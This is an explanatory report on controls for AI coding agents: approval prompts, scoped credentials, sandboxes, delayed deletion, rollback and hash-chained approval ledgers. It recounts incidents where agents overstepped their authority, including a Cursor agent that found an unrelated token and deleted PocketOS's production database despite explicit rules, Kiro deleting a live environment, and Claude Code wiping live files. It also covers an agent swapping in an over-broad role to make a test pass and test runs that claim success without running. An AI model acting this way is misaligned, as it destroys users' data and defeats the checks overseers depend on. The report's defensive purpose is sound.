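Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files containing planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time looking at the labeled parts, up to 60% more for complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read those parts no more thoroughly. The researchers did not record which faults the reviewers found.

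In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between two AI-written repairs for the same vulnerability. The researchers had already confirmed that both repairs worked, so the choices show which repair participants preferred, not how well they could find faults.

The closest evidence on how well people detect problems is *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which observed 14 coding sessions with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that a page for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other found a problem by asking the assistant whether there were further security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities. The sample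 is tiny, and the participants were building software rather than formally reviewing it.

AI-written review comments may not help reviewers much in finding serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers read AI-written reviews alongside the code. The comments redirected their attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Reviewers occupied with comments about naming may overlook more serious matters, such as database roles.

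Experience with a project could even make reviewers worse at catching copied flaws, because a familiar setting such as `shop_admin` looks normal to them. None of these studies tested this, but the paired repositories that Sun and colleagues built for agents could also be used in an experiment on people.

### Showing the evidence with the request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when a prompt shows them more information. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

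| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| All of that, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as in the third display, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

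In the invoice example, the last display showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The display did not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to check the action against the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organizing them seems to have helped further, but the estimated gain after adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Neither display was good enough when the violation depended on several linked steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

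However, reviewers took twice as long with the fullest display as with the shortest, and they rejected more legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and reviewers' error rates stayed the same, then among 10,000 requests the fullest display would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than the shortest, but reviewers would wrongly reject about 580 more legitimate ones. The estimate of 580 is uncertain because it rests on a difference of seven decisions. Still, this is a reason to reserve detailed displays for requests that could do serious damage.

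Reviewers also need to know whether they can undo an action. Salerno and colleagues suggest including this in the approval prompt, along with the method of recovery. Deleting a file that the team can restore in a minute deserves less attention than deleting the only copy of a table.

Sources disagree on whether the reviewer should see the agent's own reasoning. AWS recommends showing it with the proposed action, the supporting data and the possible consequences. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that they can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse when it could read them along with tool output. Hossain and colleagues also drew their evidence from a separate record of events rather than from the agent's account. Persuasive explanations can mislead people too, so it would be sensible to show the recorded facts first and keep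 the agent's explanation separate. However, none of these sources compared the two arrangements with human reviewers.

A useful approval request for the reporting service would show, above the changed lines, that the service reads two tables but its role can delete every table.

### Approval by level of risk

If reviewers' attention is scarce, a team has to decide which changes need it most. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes to agents themselves into three levels. Small wording changes need only automated checks. New tools also need a colleague's review. Changes that give an agent more autonomy need approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. The automated checks run first at every level, so nobody reviews a change that has already failed them.

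The online shop could sort its agents' work in a similar way:

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Edits and tests on the agent's own branch | Nobody, until the agent opens a pull request |
| Ordinary code | One colleague |
| Database roles, network rules and deployment workflows | The owner of the affected system |
| Deleting production data | Two people, after a rehearsal |

The program that assigns the level becomes a security control. AWS advises against letting a language model make that decision if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could write text that makes a dangerous request look minor. Fixed rules should decide, perhaps with a model's assessment as one input. The rules also have to cover the combined effect of multiple actions. In a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always avoided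 approval when the rules had no limit on the total. Adding that limit stopped the attack every time.

People can also reduce prompts by approving a kind of action in advance. AWS recommends making each standing permission revocable and limiting it to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. Permission to run any Python program, unlike permission to run one named test script, allows almost any action, and Anthropic finds rules that broad in many users' settings.

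Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan had another group write general rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but participants then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The percentages cover somewhat different requests, because "never" rules had already blocked some actions. Writing the rules may have made participants feel protected. *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes from its simulation that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

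One plan or pull request can also replace dozens of prompts. The figures on rejected plans suggest that people engage more with decisions of that size, until a pull request becomes too long to read. A team can limit the length of pull requests or ask the agent to split its work, putting database permissions in a separate change from the report code. A reviewer would then see the `shop_admin` line in a change of five lines instead of five hundred.

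If nobody answers an approval request, AWS suggests passing it to a second reviewer after a set time and, for risky operations, blocking the action if there is still no decision. Its guidance on changes to agents allows automatic approval after a delay only for low-risk changes. If a team used automatic approval for everything, more would go through without review on its busiest days.

### Who may approve

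Separation of duties requires that someone other than the person who wants a change approve it. Coding agents make this rule easy to break by accident. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account, the employee who asked for the work is not listed as the pull request's author, so a rule that only stops authors from approving their own pull requests would let that employee approve it. To prevent this, the team has to treat whoever asked for the work as the author.

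The repository can then enforce the decision. On a *protected branch*, the hosting site rejects changes that don't meet set conditions, such as passing tests and an approval from a named group. GitHub's own coding agent has a similar limit. Salerno and colleagues reported in October 2026 that it can create commits and push them to a dedicated branch but can't push directly to the project's default branch. Some of their interviewees wanted to keep agents away from such operations entirely.

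Protection ensures that somebody approves a change, but not that they have read it. The choice of approver also matters. Amazon reportedly planned to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, but a senior engineer can catch a copied role only if they know what it permits or have a reason to look it up. For the reporting service, the best approver may be whoever runs the database, because that person has to deal with the consequences and has no stake in Monday's report.

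Reviewers can also refuse to start until a pull request meets certain conditions. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a pull request. They wanted a limited scope, a rationale based on the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and someone to answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. These conditions return some of the work to the person who ran the agent. Rahman and colleagues also cite a count that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. 78% of those policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74% required human involvement.

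### The case for and against automated approval

The argument for automated approval is that many people now approve nearly everything, disable the prompts or merge without review, so a classifier that checks every command without fatigue is an improvement even if it makes mistakes. It also leaves people more time for decisions that need them. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees expects distrust of AI-written code to fade as distrust of compilers did. Most programmers stopped checking the output of compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, long ago. But a compiler follows a precise definition of what its output should do, while an agent works from a request that may omit most of the requirements.

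The classifier's results on real work are also less reassuring than its results in the experiment. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user authorized, and the earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

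In the auto mode design that Anthropic describes, an agent can edit files inside the project without the classifier checking the edits, because the team can review them later. Auto mode would therefore let through the line that gives the reporting service `shop_admin`, and reviewers would have to catch it in the pull request.

Automated review of pull requests has a weaker record. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. Much of the AI tools' feedback was noise. But the difference in merge rates is weak evidence about whether the tools judged correctly, because maintainers may have left their least promising pull requests to AI tools.

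Making a classifier more accurate would not settle who has the authority to approve a command. The classifier can compare the command with the user's request, but it has no information about, for example, the company's promise to a customer not to move certain data. Someone who knows about that promise has to make the decision and answer for it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production, and calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its experiment suggests that people rarely review carefully when they face a long series of prompts, so this advice is practical only if production changes reach the reviewer separately from routine commands and in small numbers. In the shop, a classifier could handle the hundreds of commands that an agent runs while it builds the reporting service. The database's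 owner would then only have to decide which tables the service may read.

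## Limiting what can be executed, and undoing it

The owner of the online shop's database may decide that the reporting service should read only two tables, but that policy doesn't stop an agent whose credential gives access to more. The program around the model handles approval prompts, while the database checks only the credential, so a command sent by another route runs whether or not anyone approved it.

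Adding more confirmation steps does little about this. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, several people argued that an agent trying to delete something would answer "Are you sure?" itself, or look up the second of two required requests and send that too. One programmer described services that first list what a change would affect and return a one-time code to confirm it. This protects against an agent only if the code goes to a person or a separate program, because an agent that receives the code can send it back itself.

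### Giving the agent less to act with

The alternative is to keep the dangerous credential away from the agent. In the shop, the agent would start with read-only access to logs, code and the database's structure. Even read access should be narrow, because an agent can expose data without destroying any. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) repeats a story from Archit Lohokare, who runs a company that sells credential management. An agent asked to create a sample database found a key to a remote server and copied real personal data into a test database that the whole team could read.

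When a task needs more access, a separate program can issue a credential for that task alone. Suppose the agent needs to test the gift-card column in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The program issues a token that can alter one staging table for 15 minutes, and the database checks the token's scope and expiry with every request. If the token is left in a file, an agent that finds it after it expires can't use it. But an agent can delete a database in less than 15 minutes, so the token needs a narrow scope as well as a short lifetime.

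Some services don't offer narrow credentials. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that a password for the hosted database Prisma Postgres gives access to the whole database and can't be made read-only. The maker of a tool can also remove a dangerous command. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma has no reset command and no shadow database. The shadow database was the feature involved when an agent emptied a developer's live database in July. An agent with a powerful credential could still send a deletion directly to the database.

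The agent's commands should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that holds only what the task needs. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Amazon in which sandboxed shell commands have no network access and stop after a time limit. A separate tool can fetch web pages, but only from hosts that a person has listed. A sandbox gives much less protection if it contains a production credential and lets the agent contact the cloud provider.

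Only one simple program, with no language model in it, can write to production. It takes an approved change, applies fixed checks such as "no database deletions", runs the change with its own credential and records the result. PostgresAI's Actor is one example. The program follows only fixed rules, so hostile text can't override them. Its credential is very powerful, so the agent must not be able to edit the program, its rules or its list of approved changes.

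Eisenach and colleagues apply the same principle throughout L3M, where an agent can never extend its own permissions. They also give a computer-checked proof that an agent can't start a helper with more permissions than its own. They don't claim to have proved the whole system safe, and a misled agent can still do any damage its permissions allow.

In the shop, the executing program could also give each new service its own database role. The code would then no longer have to name a role, so there would be no `shop_admin` setting for the agent to copy. Someone would still have to decide what the new role may do.

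### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the company lost its production database on April 24, 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. To fix the problem, the agent searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume, a unit of cloud storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway. The volume held the production data and its backups, and the deletion took a single request and nine seconds.

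Reports differ on which credential the agent used. Smith writes that it found an AWS key, used it to reach the database, and then looked for the backups. Both companies involved contradict this. Crane says the agent used a Railway token created for adding and removing web domains. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the agent found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine, with access to everything in the account. Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same request to Railway, which contains no separate command to delete backups.

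Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but its setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Those options mainly limit where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's database.

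On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and PocketOS's clients had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and Crane announced on April 27 that the company had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports.

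A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. So would a sandbox that blocked requests to Railway, if the task in staging didn't need them. A delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse. Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay and a way to review changes before they took effect, but the agent used the API, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the delay to the API.

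Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. When he asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, though an agent's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. Code review would not have prevented the deletion either, because there was no pull request to review.

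### The AWS Cost Explorer disruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on cloud computing. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave such tools the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

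Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had asked about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action. It told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro requests authorization by default.

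TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another AI tool. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a role can be too broad and an agent can also make a bad choice with it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the engineer would have chosen to. In both accounts, the role allowed more than it should have, so a narrower role would have stopped the change whether a person or an agent proposed it.

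Kiro's default request for authorization is a weaker safeguard, because the engineer who answers it may be the one who wants the problem fixed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A second engineer might well have objected to deleting a live environment, if the request had made the deletion clear. Backups would probably have made little difference, since neither account mentions lost data. Customers lost 13 hours of service, and a rehearsed way to rebuild the environment could have shortened the outage.

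### The test folder that led to live files

A third incident shows that an agent can delete the wrong files even when it is working on the right folder. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in 103 seconds. The only source is the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

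According to a Ukrainian summary of the story, the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyzed stock options, working only on copies. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last involved rebuilding a test folder that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the live files. While clearing out the test folder, the agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was meant to delete.

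A sandbox containing only the test folder would have prevented the loss, because the files the junctions pointed to would not have been in it. L3M's file tools guard against the same mistake on Linux by refusing to follow links. Requiring approval would probably not have prevented the loss, since a request to clear out a test folder looks harmless. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore their contents, because the deletion had also destroyed its stored copies. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* notes that other developers criticized the lack of a remote backup, which would have limited the loss to recent work.

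A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex reports that a command to delete a small temporary folder appears to have deleted the whole workspace. The command passed through several programs, one of which probably dropped the folder's name. An agent needs permission to change its workspace, so the protection against this mistake is a recent copy stored elsewhere.

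### Controls that work after release

Some harmful changes will get past every earlier check. Deploying in steps, or *gradual rollout*, exposes few customers to them at first. With an *automatic halt*, a monitoring program stops the release if errors rise above a set threshold. The agent that wrote the change should not be able to adjust the threshold.

Suppose the shop handles 6,000 checkouts an hour and a new version makes 5% of them fail. In half an hour, about 150 checkouts would fail if the version were released to everyone, compared with one or two if it were released to 1% of customers.

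However, the first stage could easily miss the fault, because it would include only 30 checkouts and there is a 21% chance that none of them would fail. A second stage with 10% of customers would include 300 checkouts and almost certainly reveal the problem. Small early stages therefore protect against severe faults, but milder ones take more traffic or time to detect.

Gradual rollout limits a change's *blast radius*, the damage one failure can do. Amazon's briefing note on its retail outages listed a "high blast radius" as one feature of the incidents, according to Ars Technica. But some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be rolled out gradually. A gradual rollout also won't reveal that the reporting service has excessive permissions, because the report works at every stage.

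The equivalent safeguard for deletions is a delay. The losses at PocketOS and in the junction incident took 9 and 103 seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to intervene. Under *delayed deletion*, the system marks the data for removal and erases it only after a set time. Abdelwahab says that Railway records when the deletion is due and waits until then. It also emails the customer a link for restoring the volume.

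The delay has to apply to every way of deleting the data, and it has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. If an agent deleted the shop's sales archive on Friday evening, a 48-hour delay would run out on Sunday evening, before the Monday report failed. The agent shouldn't be able to skip the delay, though a person may need to, for example to erase a customer's data on request.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. In practice, this requires a separate account, preferably with another provider, and a rule that prevents even the backup program from erasing recent copies. A backup on the same volume as the data, as at PocketOS, is convenient for undoing a bad edit but is lost if the volume is deleted.

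The team also has to practice *rollback*, returning to an earlier version of the program or data. A regular drill would restore the latest backup to an empty system, check that the shop works, and record how long this took and how recent the data was. At PocketOS, a drill could have shown that the newest backup outside the volume was three months old.

Rolling back a deployment removes the faulty code from production but not from the repository, where later agents can still copy it. To prevent that, the team has to revert the merge too.

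### What rollback cannot restore

An action is reversible if the team can return everything that matters to its earlier state. L3M, for example, saves a file's old contents before an agent changes it. Many actions are only partly reversible because their effects spread beyond the system the team controls.

| Action | What the team can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a sales report with wrong totals | The earlier version of the program | The emails, and any decisions based on them |
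| Deleting a database | The data in the last backup | Orders since then are missing, though customers have paid for them |
| Releasing gift cards, then returning to the old version | The old program | Orders that the old program can't read correctly |
| Restarting the checkout | The running service | Purchases that customers gave up on |
| Publishing a password | A file without the password | Anyone who copied the password can use it until the team disables it |

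PocketOS ran into the second problem. After Crane restored the old backup, newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the database with Stripe's records.

Leaked secrets are the hardest case. In October 2026, attackers with no connection to a customer's coding agent broke into Railway itself. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) explains that they obtained and decrypted stored settings, which often include passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The attackers used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in unauthorized AI use, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*.

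Restoring a backup can't make a stolen key secret again, so the owner has to disable the key. Datta warns that creating a new Prisma Postgres password leaves the old one working. Short-lived credentials help because many would expire before a thief could use them.

### What the limits cost

Restrictions slow down repairs. If the shop's checkout fails completely, the shop loses about 1,000 checkouts during a ten-minute wait for approval. Teams therefore often keep an emergency credential that a named person can activate for a short time, with an alert to colleagues. This avoids the wait, but the credential is as dangerous as the one the team took away from the agent. If people use it every week, it has become the normal way to change production.

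Narrow permissions also take work to maintain. The shop would replace one database role with six, or twelve if staging and production each have their own, and someone would have to decide which services may read each new table. Delayed deletion can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault to Railway because deleted volumes were still on the list, and kept repeating the deletions. The deletions had worked, but the volumes were still in the 48-hour delay before removal. An agent could make the same mistake and start looking for a more forceful command.

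These frustrations lead people to grant broader permissions. Lohokare says developers tend to give an agent wide access at the start so it won't stall later. He sells a remedy for this, but Railway's account of the PocketOS token fits his description. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a discussion of another accidental deletion, one user called Cursor's list of permitted commands "terrible" because nearly everything still needed manual confirmation. The user wanted to let the agent run everything except a list of forbidden commands, which is less work but protects only against the dangerous commands someone has thought of.

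A team can reduce this pressure by making narrowly scoped credentials easy to get. If an agent can request a suitable one and receive it within seconds, its user has little reason to leave a powerful token on the disk.

### Letting agents act alone

Some actions may not need a person's approval. Eisenach and colleagues argue that people's attention is the one resource that doesn't grow as agents do more work, so it should be reserved for actions that nobody can undo. Evidence on approval fatigue supports this. During an outage at night, an agent that can restart a failed reporting service immediately may also do less harm than one that waits for an engineer to wake up.

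L3M lets agents act without review if the system can undo the action or if a person has limited the action's reach beforehand. The second condition is weaker because it lets an agent push code to an approved repository without asking, even though nobody can take back what others have already downloaded. Eisenach and colleagues concede that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

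An action can also look more reversible than it is. Recreating a deleted environment can be slow even if files describe how to rebuild it, and customers in the Kiro incident reportedly waited 13 hours. Before a team lets an agent take an action alone, someone should reverse that action under realistic conditions and measure how long it takes.

An agent's good record helps in deciding what it may execute, but it can mislead. If an agent has restarted a service 300 times without causing harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, assuming that the restarts were independent and future ones will be similar. That rate may be acceptable for a service that produces a weekly report but not for one that handles checkout. The record also covers only restarts, so it does not justify giving the agent a credential that allows other actions.

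The executing program can enforce the boundary. In the shop, it could let the agent restart the reporting service twice an hour, and return it to the previous version if the database's structure hasn't changed since that version. A third restart within the hour would need a person's approval, because the fault is probably persistent by then.

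## Records that link an approval to the action taken

The program that executes changes in the online shop should run only approved changes, so it needs a way to recognize them. A log line such as "Owner approved the reporting service, 14:05" doesn't show which version of the code the owner approved, whether the owner saw what the service's database role permits, or which of the company's rules applied at the time.

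After a failure, an investigator can read the record of an approval to work out what happened. A program can also require that record before it takes an action. The investigator can fill gaps in a vague record by asking people, but the program can only compare the record with the action it is about to take.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents make the second use more important. The person who approved a merge used to hold the credential for it, so merges rarely happened without them. Now an agent may hold the credential while someone reviews the change on another screen, and the merge can go ahead without approval.

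### How a guarded commit works

In a *guarded commit*, an action cannot go ahead without an approval record. The design covers actions that are hard to undo, such as merging code or publishing an article. It relies on *hashes*, short fingerprints that a program computes from data. Changing one character of a file gives it a different hash.

For the reporting service, the steps would be:

1. A manager program, separate from the agent, notes the current version of the company's approval policy. It also notes the current end of the ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter.
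2. A validator checks the plan of work to confirm that every route to the merge passes through the right kind of approval.
3. The system saves the evidence for the reviewer, such as the changed lines, test results and scan warnings.
4. The database's owner approves, edits or rejects the change, and the system adds the decision to the ledger.
5. The executing program, which alone holds the merge credential, checks the ledger entry against the pending merge.

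A shortened ledger entry might look like this:

```yaml
action:    merge reporting service
change:    hash 4be1...     # the exact lines the owner approved
evidence:  hash a07c...     # what the review page displayed
policy:    version 7
gate:      database owner's approval
decision:  approve, by the database owner, 14:05
```

The executing program merges the code only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the program checks | Example of a failure |
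|---|---|---|
| Right approval for the path taken | The steps that actually ran include the approval they required | The change touches database roles, but only an ordinary code reviewer approved it |
| Same policy and ledger state | The decision used the versions noted at the start | The company changed its policy before the owner decided |
| Same change | The hash of the pending change matches the approved one | The agent edited a file after the approval |
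| Valid reuse or automation | Any reused decision or automatic rule fits the present case | The earlier reviewer no longer has authority over the database |

The path comes from the workflow software, never from the model, so an agent can't simply claim that it went through review.

Keeping each run on one policy version prevents it from mixing old and new rules. However, a run that started and was approved under version 7 could still finish under those rules after version 8 is introduced. A team that tightens a rule in an emergency would have to cancel the runs already in progress.

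### When a file changes after approval

Suppose the owner approves the reporting service at 14:05 with its own narrow role. At 14:20 a test fails because the service also needs a third table. The agent replaces the role with `shop_admin`, and the test passes. At 14:30 the executing program computes the hash of the pending change, gets `c93d...` instead of the approved `4be1...`, and blocks the merge. The change goes back to the owner. If the only record were the log line "Owner approved the reporting service", that line would still be true, and the service would be deployed with permission to delete every table.

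The program would also refuse if the agent had only corrected a typo in a comment, since any difference changes the hash. If the owner edits the change during review, the ledger entry holds the hashes of the version before the edit, the edit itself and the result. The program then accepts only the result.

A hash protects only the data that went into it. A wildcard in a library's version number, for example, can still bring unreviewed code into production. For infrastructure, a team should therefore hash the saved Terraform plan as well as the source files. The effect of a database command also depends on the live data, which a hash of the command doesn't cover.

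Some existing tools provide part of the link between an approval and the action taken. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that GitHub's branch protection can tie an approval to the current state of the changed code, but not to saved evidence, a policy version or the path taken. The permission prompts in Claude Code and Cursor stop a command until someone answers, but leave no approval record for a later program to check.

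### Tests of the guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of their design on artificial plans and on records of past work. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

The validator made no mistakes on 999 artificial plans. The faulty plans lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had one that covered only some branches of the work. This is a good sign for the algorithm, but the researchers wrote both the plans and the faults, and they did not test an agent trying to bypass the executing program.

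They also replayed 271,035 public records of pull requests, translations and writing suggestions. The hashes matched in all 252,386 records that included the reviewed text. This confirms the system can store a text and identify it again, the minimum the design needs.

The replay also estimated how many reviews a team could skip by reusing earlier decisions or adding simple rules. In this table, disagreement is the share of all decisions that differed from the original human decisions.

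| Work reviewed | Records | Skipped by reuse | Disagreement | Skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' pull requests | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Reuse saves almost no reviews on pull requests because the same change, with the same check results, rarely comes up twice. A rule that exempted changes to documentation skipped more reviews, and people had decided differently in only about 1% of all the skipped cases. The rule for short, low-risk translations did badly, because people had edited about 63% of the translations it would have let through.

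The ledger records the rule behind each decision, so the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to a single rule. An ordinary log that recorded the rule might have been enough, and they concede they did not show otherwise. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers tested the credential check on invented data.

The design fails if the agent can get the merge credential another way. Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands in an environment where they can access the user's own credentials, so a team would first have to move those credentials somewhere the agent can't access. A valid record also doesn't guarantee that the decision was good. If the owner had approved `shop_admin` at 14:05, all four conditions would hold and the program would merge it.

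### What to record about an assistant's work

An investigator needs more than the approval. For the reporting service, a useful log would contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Email a summary of sales every Monday" | Did anyone ask for this? |
| Context read | The billing service's connection settings, with the file's version | Where did the database role come from? |
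| Model and version | The model, the harness and its list of tools | Which other changes came from the same setup? |
| Proposed change | The hash of the pull request | Is this the code now in production? |
| Checks | 14 tests ran and passed | Did the checks cover anything? |
| Approver | The database's owner, under policy version 7 | Who can explain the decision? |
| Credential | The deployment program's role | What else could the program have changed? |
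| Result | Deployed at 14:31 without errors | Did the action finish? |

The number of tests run matters because a test command can report success without running any, as happened in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues.

A log of commands has to include their parameters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agents lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but omits parameters that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of a message. In the July incident with Prisma, a log without parameters would not have shown the wrong address that caused the damage.

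Entries are also more useful if they refer to each other. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry that links each tool call to its session, the agent's plan and the temporary credential it used. An investigator could then list every call that used a given credential after the plan changed. The sample also records where each call's output went, which would have revealed the raw invoice rows in Hossain and colleagues' example.

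*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording the agent's reasoning too, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. This reasoning can give an investigator leads, as long as the log separates it from the events the harness recorded.

### Protecting the log

Most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). An agent with permission to delete files could also erase the log by accident while cleaning up. The paper recommends that only the software running the agent be able to write to the log, and that the storage accept new entries but no edits.

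A *hash chain* makes edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 40, its new hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the edit by recomputing every later entry, so the team regularly sends the latest hash to another organization, or at least to an account that nobody who runs the agent can change.

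An intact chain can't reveal an action that nobody logged, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires a comparison with a second record that the agent doesn't write. The shop's database keeps its own log. If it lists four changes to the tables and the agent's log lists three, someone has to explain the fourth. The comparison is easier when each service has its own database role.

### Privacy and volume

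A complete log is a valuable target for thieves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that it may hold customers' data, the agent's reasoning and details of its credentials. Removing secrets before they reach the log is safer than trying to delete them later, and few people should be able to read what remains.

Protection against edits also makes it hard to erase personal data. If a customer asks the shop to delete their details, removing a log entry would break the hash chain. The shop could instead keep the details in separate storage and put only a hash in the log, so that it can delete the details without breaking the chain, though an investigator could no longer see what the reviewer saw. A bare hash of a phone number isn't safe, because a thief can hash every possible number until one matches. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random value to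 the number before hashing, and deleting that value along with the details.

Logs of context can also grow quickly. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, a log that saves the whole context at every step stores about 40 million tokens, while one that saves only the additions stores 400,000. A team can save more space by storing each version of a file once and referring to it by its hash. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links between pieces of data as the part of a log that takes the most resources to record and search. These links are also among the most useful entries for a team worried about copied flaws.

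### Tracing a copied flaw

Suppose the shop's database owner learns, a year later, that no new service should have used `shop_admin`. A text search finds every file that contains the name. But a missing bounds check leaves no text to search for, and an agent may have rewritten a faulty function in different words. If the log shows which files each agent read, the team can find possible copies another way:

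1. Find the commit that introduced the flaw.
2. List the sessions in which an agent read that file while it contained the flaw.
3. Inspect the changes that came out of those sessions.
4. Repeat the search for each copy, since later agents may have read the copy instead of the original.

If agents read the billing service's settings in 60 sessions but changed a database connection in only 8 of them, the team can start by inspecting those 8 changes. The team can also use the same log to trace a flaw in new code back to the older file that may be its source.

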